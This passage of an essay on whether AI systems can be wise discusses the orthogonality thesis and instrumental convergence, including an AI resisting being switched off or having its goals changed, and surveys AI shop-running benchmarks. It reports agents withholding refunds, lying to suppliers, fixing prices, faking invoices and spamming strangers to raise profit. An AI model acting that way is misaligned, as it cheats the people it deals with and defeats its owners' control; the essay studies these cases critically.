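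Other comparisons favoured the models too. In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (2024), Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues gave five chatbots an established test of what to do in social situations, and three did significantly better than the 276 people who took it. Scientific American describes a study by Danica Dillion and colleagues in which 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes an ethics column.

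*When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports two studies, with 210 participants in total, in which experts compared advice from language models with the most popular replies on Reddit. The experts ranked the models' advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. GPT-4o outperformed the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A newer model can therefore do better on benchmarks but give worse advice.

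None of this settles whether the models are wise. Grossmann told Robson that showing something that resembles wise reasoning and using it are "very different things". The best argument for his view is that a model was trained on countless advice columns and can reproduce their tone, including phrases such as "it depends" and "try to see her side". A fluent student could do the same in an exam and still handle conflicts at home unwisely.

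The best reply comes from Eddy Chen and colleagues, who demand that machines and people be treated equally, since psychologists also score people's wisdom from what they say. But critics have a reason to treat machines differently here, as they do with IQ scores. Grossmann found that people with higher wisdom scores reported happier relationships and greater satisfaction with life, so a person's score gives information about them beyond the interview. Nobody has shown that a model's score predicts its conduct in the same way. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) argues more broadly against attributing psychological profiles to models.

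A system's behavior when nobody has asked it to be wise would be better evidence. Sun and colleagues' test provides this kind of evidence, because the agents encountered the conflict while trying to answer a question. The agents fell well short by that standard, though the same models could probably write a good essay on intellectual humility.

### Experience, a stake and concern for others

An essay in Scientific American repeats the objection that language models know text and not the world. When applied to wisdom, the strongest version of this objection is that chatbots get little feedback on their advice. A counsellor whose client returns a month later finds out whether the advice worked, but a chatbot usually doesn't, so it can repeat the same mistake with thousands of people.

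On the other hand, much of human experience is recorded in writing such as letters, novels and case histories, and no person could live through more than a tiny part of it. The conflicting results on age also suggest that living longer doesn't by itself make people wiser. Wisdom may depend instead on learning from how one's decisions turn out, which an AI agent could do if it kept records and got feedback from its users.

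In a Knowledge at Wharton article, the business professor Christian Terwiesch says that people seeking advice look for "somebody who has suffered, who has loved". This may explain why they would rather listen to a person than to an AI, but it doesn't show that the person's advice is better. The same article reports that the preference weakened once people saw the quality of the AI's answers.

Joseph Chen's definition of intelligence requires an agent to benefit from its own predictions, which gives it a stake in the outcome. Research on wisdom, however, suggests that self-interest can impair judgement. *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* reports three experiments in which 693 participants reasoned more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. The difference disappeared when they viewed their own problem from a distance, as an outsider would. An AI system advising a user about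 their marriage might have an advantage because it is always an outsider.

An adviser who will suffer for bad advice has a reason to check their advice carefully, and others have a reason to trust it. Johnson and colleagues note that people's promises are credible partly because breaking them risks their reputation and brings on painful emotions such as shame and guilt. AI systems don't share this emotional system. Having something to lose therefore seems to matter more for being trusted than for reasoning well.

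Concern for others is the hardest of the three to leave out. Without it, a con artist who knows the limits of his knowledge, sees things from his victim's point of view and adapts to every situation would count as wise. Both Sternberg's theory and the consensus model exclude him. The case is more than hypothetical, since *PerSo* shows that a system can already match the best people at persuasion while understanding its audience less well than they do.

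The case for leaving concern for others out is that researchers can measure humility and perspective-taking without first agreeing on what is good. Johnson and colleagues mostly leave it out, although they accept that it is part of wisdom. They would teach AI systems wise ways of reasoning instead of the "right" values, because people disagree about values and today's values may turn out to be mistaken. They also observe that people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good, possibly because cooperation benefits people who deal with each other repeatedly or have a reputation to protect.

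That explanation may not apply to machines. A chatbot that talks to a stranger once and keeps no record of the conversation has no relationship to preserve, though the company that sells it has a reputation. Ways of reasoning also reflect values. For example, Johnson and colleagues suggest a bias towards inaction when an action might cause harm, but this favours those who benefit from the status quo.

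AI might also help people become wiser without being wise itself. For this purpose, its ability to ask good questions matters more than its ability to give good verdicts. Grossmann has considered building a devil's advocate that challenges a person's view of their own situation, and *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that guided conversations with a language model can make people more humble about their beliefs.

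The forum post *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* warns against relying on AI advice whose reasons nobody can check, like that of a game program that recommends strong moves but can only justify them after the fact. Someone who gets advice from a colleague about a patient can ask what the colleague knows and then read the records. They can check an AI system's advice in a similar way when it rests on facts they can look up, but not when it rests on a judgement about which of two people should give way.

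## Whether intelligence includes choosing good goals

Deciding which of two people should give way requires judging which goals are worth pursuing as well as how to achieve them. "Wisely" in the everyday definition could refer to either judgement. A thief who robs a bank using as little time and equipment as possible uses resources wisely to achieve his goal, but the goal is a bad use of them. If "wisely" covers goals too, a machine with terrible goals can't be intelligent, however capable it is.

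### Hume and Aristotle on means and ends

A person shows instrumental rationality by adopting suitable means to their ends. Substantive rationality also requires ends that there is good reason to pursue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a button will do it. He ought to press it if people's reasons come from their desires. But if reasons come from what is valuable regardless of what anyone desires, he presumably ought not to, even though his plan is coherent.

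The philosopher David Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By passions he meant desires and emotions. He argued that desires can't conflict with the truth because, unlike beliefs, they don't represent the world. In his view, we can call a desire unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads us to choose means that won't work. For example, someone who wants a fruit because they wrongly think it is delicious will stop wanting it when they learn that it isn't. But a person could prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on their finger without making either kind of mistake.

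Philosophers often use "Humean" for the view that instrumental rationality is the only kind of practical rationality, but Hume may not have held it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, when someone chose bad means, Hume faulted the false belief behind the choice, not the choice itself. Many scholars conclude that he thought actions could be neither reasonable nor unreasonable.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal we set ourselves. It deserves praise if the goal is noble, and otherwise it is "mere smartness". Practical wisdom requires cleverness and also virtue, which makes us aim at the right goal. Aristotle argues that deliberation starts from a view of what is best and that wickedness distorts this view, so it is "impossible to be practically wise without being good".

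For Aristotle, a person with bad ends is mistaken, while Hume would find no error of reason in the ends themselves. Sternberg's balance theory, which directs wisdom towards the common good, fits Aristotle's view. So does the everyday definition, if "wisely" applies to goals. But it then defines something close to practical wisdom, and we would still need a word for the ability Aristotle called cleverness.

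### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is very like cleverness. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. He pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with each point on the graph representing a possible agent. For example, an extremely intelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on an island or to make as many paperclips as possible.

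The thesis allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The main argument for the thesis is that a search for effective plans can serve any goal. Hume's theory of motivation would support the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, the agent might have desires that override them, or might be highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

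Bostrom also considers a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pain except on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man could still be an excellent planner, and so intelligent in the relevant sense.

Petersen doubts this in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), using a version of the case by the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will care about the pain and cancel, so she has to find a way to stop herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her strange goal makes her a worse planner. This suggests that skill at planning does limit which goals an agent can have, but mainly by ruling out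 goals that conflict with themselves over time. A machine whose goal is always to make paperclips does not have this conflict.

People who warn about AI risk use the orthogonality thesis to answer those who expect a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds people in almost every intellectual field, to be benevolent because it is so intelligent. Bostrom adds a second thesis, instrumental convergence, to explain why even a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous. Agents with very different final goals would find many of the same things useful, including survival, better technology, more resources and protection against changes to their goals. An agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips might keep using resources to check that it had made 32, if it had no better use for them. People could get in its way because they use resources too and might try to switch it off.

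### What a definition can rule out

If intelligence includes having good goals, the orthogonality thesis is false by definition. A machine that turned the planet into paperclips would not count as intelligent, but it would be no less able to outwit anyone who tried to stop it. We could call it extremely clever in Aristotle's sense and ask the same questions about it as before. Bostrom similarly warns that a system can fail demanding standards of rationality and still be very powerful.

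Bostrom's own definition doesn't prove much about danger either. If "intelligence" means only skill at reaching goals, then unsurprisingly that skill can serve bad ones. The orthogonality thesis concerns which agents are possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not imply that every combination of intelligence and goals would be easy to build. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people defend this modest claim and then argue as if they had shown that bad goals are likely, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. The objection is fair wherever someone uses the thesis alone to estimate a risk, because showing that an agent is possible doesn't show how likely it is to be built.

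### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the argument in which the thesis usually appears. They reconstruct it as follows:

1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity, meaning that it could lead to our extinction.

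Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but each with a different meaning of "intelligence". When people argue for the first premise, they imagine something like a human mind but better, which is general intelligence. When they argue for the second, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. The conclusion doesn't follow if the word changes meaning between the premises, and Müller and Cannon argue that keeping one meaning makes at least one premise doubtful.

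| Meaning used in both premises | First premise: AI would be out of control | Second premise: any goals are possible |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | Plausible | Doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a superior mind should be able to as well |
| Instrumental intelligence | Doubtful, because a superhuman Go program knows nothing beyond the board | Plausible |

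A Go program could become dangerous if it took into account facts beyond the board, such as that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame. In their comparison, a foot soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They regard the ability to widen the frame as a mark of general intelligence.

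Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved Go program. Defenders of the risk argument expect it to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances. But they don't expect it to realise that stabbing a person hurts them and should therefore be avoided, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

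They consider two ways to repair the argument. One is to assume that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing for a machine to discover by reflecting. They say that anyone who assumes this should state it openly and defend it. The other is to suppose that the machine sees what is right but lacks the motivation to do it. They think this raises difficult questions too, including whether a superintelligence could lack motivation altogether. They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence. They add that instrumental AI could still do great and perhaps catastrophic damage, and that they may have made a mistake.

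### Replies that use one meaning throughout

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would need a standard for comparing goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers switching to protecting ecosystems. Its goal is still to make paperclips while it is deciding, so it will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be the one it already has.

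An agent sometimes has reason to change its own goals. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the machine and its paperclips unless it adopts the new goal, and promises it a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The machine accepts for the sake of the paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) treats such cases as counterexamples to a strong version of the thesis, which holds that more or less any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment. The cases don't rule out a weak version, which requires only that each combination be possible in some suitable environment. Bostrom mentions another exception, in which an agent deletes a rarely used part of its goals because it isn't worth the storage it takes up. Using resources well can therefore lead an agent to change its goals without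 making them better.

Häggström also answers the charge of arbitrariness. He says a superintelligence could consider any thought that a person can, but would be less likely to accept a false one, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If a machine's only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the thought that killing everyone has negative utility would be false if the number of wins stayed the same.

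This reply is too quick, because it translates moral claims into the machine's own terms before judging them. Stabbing a person hurts them, whatever anyone's goals are, and a superintelligent Go program would know that. The philosopher Leonard Dung gives a better reply in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* The machine might understand morality superbly and even write excellent papers on ethics, but that would not mean it cared about being moral. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence, including skill at moral reasoning, from final goals.

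Müller and Cannon's own example also supports their critics. Their general gives up a battle to win the war, but she can do this without asking whether the war is worth winning. Similarly, a Go program that reasons about its electricity supply considers more than the game, but only to serve a goal it never evaluates. Considering more factors in pursuit of a goal is different from judging the goal, so the line between them isn't arbitrary.

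We can therefore restate the risk argument without changing the meaning of any word. The first premise is that AI could become far better than people at prediction, planning and finding means in almost every field, and that people could not then control it. The second is that a system with this skill could have final goals that it would best achieve by harming people. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues along these lines, describing AI systems as very good at means-ends reasoning and observing that this skill doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

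The restated argument is a valid argument that some risk exists, but it includes no estimate of the size of that risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* notes that the philosopher Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not think power is one of them. Häggström estimates the risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%, for reasons that go well beyond the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon concede that a highly capable instrumental system could cause a catastrophe, so part of their disagreement with him is about whether to call such a system superintelligent.

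The replies still have to explain why people sometimes change their final goals. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This view has trouble explaining hunger strikers. Dung also suggests that people and machines may differ. A biologist asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not come to see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He admits that this is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal.

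### Whether understanding morality would change a machine's goals

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are objectively true. If they are right, a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover that its goal is wrong and give it up. Häggström points out that this outcome depends on three assumptions: moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them makes the agent act on them. He calls these together the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and concedes that if they hold, most of his reply to Müller and Cannon fails.

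The third assumption is a strong form of moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an action to be right brings some motivation to do it. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. These figures don't show how many accept both, and Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate anyone who is psychologically normal or practically rational, which a machine might not be.

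Dung argues that even strong internalism would not protect us. A professor of moral philosophy might argue brilliantly about right and wrong and be completely unmoved by it. Strong internalists don't deny that such a person could exist, but they say she isn't making sincere moral judgements, perhaps because she uses "ought" only to report what other people call obligatory. They would have to say the same about a machine that said killing is wrong and then killed everyone, which Dung remarks "is not comforting".

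A realist could answer that this machine isn't a superintelligence, because a superintelligence surpasses people in every field, including sincere moral judgement. But then the dispute is about a definition again, and the machine is just as dangerous whatever we call it. To give us reason to think we're safer, a realist would have to show that a system can't, or probably won't, become very good at planning without also acquiring moral motivation.

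The philosopher Peter Railton has proposed something like the weaker claim. According to Dung, Railton hypothesizes that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally depend on each other, and he supports this partly with research on cognitive deficits in psychopaths. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic, because intelligence evolved to serve an organism's needs and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence and values develop separately in animals, but a weaker reason to expect those values to be good, since a predator's intelligence also serves its needs.

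The way developers train AI is evidence that a capable system can have almost any goal. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify, and Dung argues that this method can make a system excellent at pursuing almost any reward. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles for ever because this earned them points. Dung leaves open whether an equally wide range of rewards could produce a system that solves complex problems in the real world. If only certain rewards can, great ability would limit the goals a system could have.

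Petersen gives a different reason for hope, which is that designers can't write down a complex goal in full. Even "make paperclips" leaves it unclear whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, a machine that turned all the paper and all the people into paperclips would defeat its own purpose. A superintelligence would therefore have to learn what its final goal is, and Petersen argues it would do this by looking for the most coherent combination of goals and beliefs. He compares this with Scrooge, who comes to value warmth over money and is better for it.

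Coherence alone doesn't lead to kindness. Petersen himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. Petersen expects a superintelligence to have further beliefs that would make it ethical, but his argument depends mostly on that expectation. A machine could also work out exactly what its designers meant by a cruel instruction.

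Language models have weakened one part of the old picture, the idea of a machine that takes requests too literally. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes asking a model whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly. The model said no. This shows that it understood the request, but Dung's distinction between understanding and motivation still applies, and the paper notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to say so. The paper makes a stronger argument about the known cases in which systems learned a different goal from the intended one. It argues that none comes close to the error that a catastrophe would require, and that many involve very simple systems. These cases are evidence about how likely bad goals are, which neither definition of intelligence can provide.

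Machines that followed an objective morality might still not act in our favour. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will pursue the good whether or not its designers want it to. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of how, if the good were simply the greatest amount of pleasure, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to convert matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains would be very inefficient by that standard. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure.

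Häggström also describes the possibility that only a limited number of goals stay stable under reflection, some much better for people than others. This falls between the orthogonality thesis, under which a machine that keeps revising its goals could settle on almost any goal, and the Moral Realism Tall Order, under which it would settle on one. Designers would then need to find out which starting goals lead to the better ones.

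## AI agents that manage a budget

When an AI agent runs a shop, the owner gives it a goal, usually to make a profit, and money, stock and time to pursue it. The shop's accounts are direct evidence of how well the agent uses these resources, and its messages to customers and suppliers show what it is willing to do to make money.

### Claude's office shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, started with a sum of money and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, email wholesalers, set prices, keep notes and chat with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs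 staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesalers.

Claudius found suppliers quickly, even for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and refused to sell dangerous goods. But it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told people to pay into an account it had made up. After a joke about a tungsten cube started a fashion for metal cubes, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get it free. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius replied that this was an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within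 days.

That is a poor use of money, and it also shows Claudius failing to learn from how its decisions turn out, which is part of wisdom. Claudius showed a little more creativity when it launched a "Custom Concierge" service for ordering special items in advance, although an employee had suggested the idea.

The second phase went better. Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025) describes newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5) and better tools, including customer records, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost. Claudius also had to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product, which Anthropic counts among the changes that helped most. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. The model, the tools and the rules all changed, and customers had also grown tired of begging for discounts,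 so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from a more capable model.

An AI manager called Seymour Cash helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions until an employee told them a 1958 US law bans such deals. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

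Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made the agents do business like a friend who wants to be nice. In Sternberg's balance theory, wisdom involves being kind to customers but also weighing their interests against everyone else's, including those of the owner who pays for the cubes. Claudius gave far too much weight to the interests of whoever was talking to it.

### A simulated year with $500

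Office shops are slow and hard to compare, so Andon Labs also built a simulation. In the original version, which Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, describe, an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep a vending machine. It orders stock by email, and a language model writes the suppliers' replies. Simulated customers buy less when prices are high and more on certain days of the week or in good weather. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and the score was

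net worth = cash in hand + cash still in the machine + unsold stock at its wholesale price

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs. The human baseline was one person with no prior knowledge of the task, who finished with $844 after five hours. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales. It tried to stock goods that hadn't arrived yet, concluded that the business had failed, declared it closed, and then tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI. A person would probably have waited for the delivery. Backlund and Petersson also made the task easier for another model, GPT-4o mini, by removing the daily fee, but it sold no more than before and seemed to settle for waiting until the next day.

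These results are old. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of business, agents are scored only on their final bank balance. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods, others go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. Scores, again averaged over five runs, have risen quickly. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model in late 2025, finished with about $5,478, according to Inc. Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018 in February 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182 in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached $15,515 in September. The best models kept working at the same rate all year and got good prices by bargaining persistently or finding other suppliers.

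The second version has no human baseline, but Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong strategy could make about $63,000 from the same $500. GPT-6 Astra, the most efficient of the models, earns only about a quarter of that estimate.

A simple rule can also be hard to beat. *AutoVend* (2026) gives one agent 20 vending machines that share a warehouse, and every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five language models did worse than a conventional rule-based method of controlling stock. Such a method needs hardly any computation, so those four would fall even further behind if results were divided by resources used.

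### Profit by deceit

Opus 4.6 earned part of its $8,018 dishonestly. It offered one customer a $3.50 refund but decided not to send it. In its review of the year, quoted by Claude World, it listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies and said this had saved hundreds of dollars. It also told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, though it had also bought from competitors. The supplier cut its price by 40%.

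In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to fix prices, which is illegal in most countries, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Radio Royal reports that when a competitor ran short of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised its own price for them by 75%, an ordinary business practice during a shortage.

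Nobody had told the model to lie. Its instructions were to maximise its bank balance, and Andon Labs would judge it only on that. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, compared this to tax fraud, because someone who gets away with it has more money (AI Engineer, 2026). An ordinary business goal can therefore make misconduct attractive.

It is less clear how much the misconduct earned. Opus 4.6 made a profit of about $7,500, and unpaid refunds accounted for only a few hundred dollars of it, though the false claims to suppliers may have been worth more. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the later model Opus 4.8 still joined some price cartels, but the testers found none of the earlier deception. Opus 4.8 also earned less than its predecessors, though honesty may not explain the gap because the models differ in other ways too. dataqbs (2026) describes an evaluation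 in which GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 deceived both suppliers and customers. Running one model with and without a strict rule against lying would give a better estimate of how much the lies earn.

The problem continued after Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 invented a lower quote from a rival supplier and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 competed in the Arena and began to coordinate prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. By breaking its promise, Sol harmed the other cartel members and helped customers. Sol won with about $7,400, ahead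 of Opus 5 with about $7,000, according to TechFeed.

Models may behave worse in a simulation because nobody gets hurt, so simulations could exaggerate how badly they would treat real people. AI Engineer (2026) shows a slide on which Fable 5 reasons that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". But some agents behaved no better in a test with real money, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Each of seven models got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for over $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from a forum and sent them spam. The testers cancelled the invoices, and after 72 hours the seven agents had no revenue, so their conduct was inefficient as well as unwise.

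### What a profit score leaves out

Every model in Vending-Bench starts with the same $500, so no agent can score higher by starting with more money. Profit is also exact and easy to check. However, the score omits several resources and most of the agent's effects on other people.

- The agent's own thinking is free. A run of Vending-Bench 2 produces 60 to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that models write. At $10 per million, a price chosen only for illustration, they would cost $600 to $1,000, more than the starting balance. Andon Labs plots the cost of running each model separately. In Bottleneck Labs' test, the agents used about $2,800 of inference compute and spent only about $360 on everything else.
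- Other people's losses don't count. A dollar from a customer who is owed a refund adds as much to the balance as a dollar from a satisfied one.
- Nothing after the last day matters. A real shop that cheats its suppliers may have to find new ones, but a simulated shop that does so in December closes before they find out.
- The treatment of stock changes the best strategy. An agent that buys $200 of drinks on the last day loses nothing under the original scoring and $200 under the new one.

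The first omission concerns efficiency, and the next two concern wisdom. A profit score measures how skillfully an agent pursues its ends, but not whether those ends are good. It also doesn't measure creativity separately. Tricking a supplier may take some invention, but an agent can also earn a high score by bargaining patiently and keeping its shelves full.

### Fifteen businesses with real customers

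Agents have done much worse with real customers than in the simulation. In 2025, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test an AI-run kiosk that started with $1,000. According to Futurism, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

In April 2026 Andon Labs put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent arranged electricity, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Within about a month it had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000, some of it on the ordinary expenses of opening a café. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought the odd orders came from the agent's limited memory, since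 records of earlier purchases dropped out of the text it could process. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that a shop run by Andon Labs' agents in San Francisco was also losing money.

The latest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, came out on 5 December 2026. Three leading models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours without human help, and all fifteen businesses lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) lists the rules: no unsolicited messages, easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. These rules blocked the tactics that Bottleneck Labs had seen.

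| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra used its money best as measured by profit, although it sold nothing. An agent that left all $1,000 in the bank would have done better than every business in the test. Astra reached this conclusion itself, but Andon Labs thinks it did so more from pessimism than from data, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

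The business professors in Sternberg's survey counted knowing when not to act as part of wisdom, and Astra's restraint looks like an example. But restraint is wise only if it responds to evidence, and a pessimist would have held back even if customers had been waiting. Fable 5.2 has the better claim to creativity, since 11 purchases are at least some evidence that its ideas were useful. Its businesses included Same Day Funeral Programs and Translated by Tomorrow. These were modest inventions at best, because they applied fast delivery, which the rules already required, to familiar services.

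Seventy-seven hours is also very short for a test. A business that advertises to win its first customers often loses money early on, whoever runs it. A year-long test could reverse the order of the first two models if Fable 5.2's customers returned or recommended it to others.

### Computation as the budget

In *TasteVal*, the agent has a budget of chip time and tries to get the best research result from it. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret so that developers can't train on them, but they published a similar task that they didn't use. In that task, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and has to choose 500 million of them to train a small language model on. The score depends on how well the trained model predicts fresh text in all nine languages.

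Opus 4.8 writes and runs the code for every participant, which separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming. Participants see their scores on one set of data, but their final score comes from another, hidden set. The experts got 4 to 16 paid hours to read up on their field and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted.

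Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker one:

compute multiplier = expert's chip hours to reach that score ÷ model's chip hours to reach it

The weaker side counts as having used its whole budget. If the expert finishes behind after 40 hours, and the model passed the expert's final score at hour 20, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the model finishes behind after 40 hours, and the expert passed the model's final score at hour 10, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25.

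The figure of 2.3 for Opus 5.5 is an average over six attempts at each of seven tasks, because the model refused to do one of the eight. When Jaffe and Sherburn scored every participant on the same seven, the result was 2.25. A model's multipliers often differ greatly from task to task, so a different selection of tasks could change the average substantially. However, comparing a model's typical attempt with the best human attempt favours the experts.

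Separating the researcher from the programmer seems to matter little. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 when it only proposed experiments and 0.80 when it also wrote and ran the code, and doing both cost about half as much. A clear score matters more. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from an older model, Opus 5.0, on four tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts could still see their scores, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would do under equal conditions. Real research seldom has a quick, reliable score, and leading laboratories run many large experiments at once, whereas *TasteVal* allows one at a time on a single chip.

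Within those limits, Opus 5.5 used computation more efficiently than the experts, and Jaffe and Sherburn found no rule violations in its final submissions. They discarded submissions that broke the rules, most commonly by training on data reserved for checking. Andon Labs, by contrast, reports misconduct in Vending-Bench but still counts the proceeds toward the score.

The evidence that the models are creative is weaker, since they invented no new component here and failed to match a human invention in Epoch AI's test. A researcher can save a lot of chip time by choosing well among known methods, so high efficiency isn't evidence of originality.

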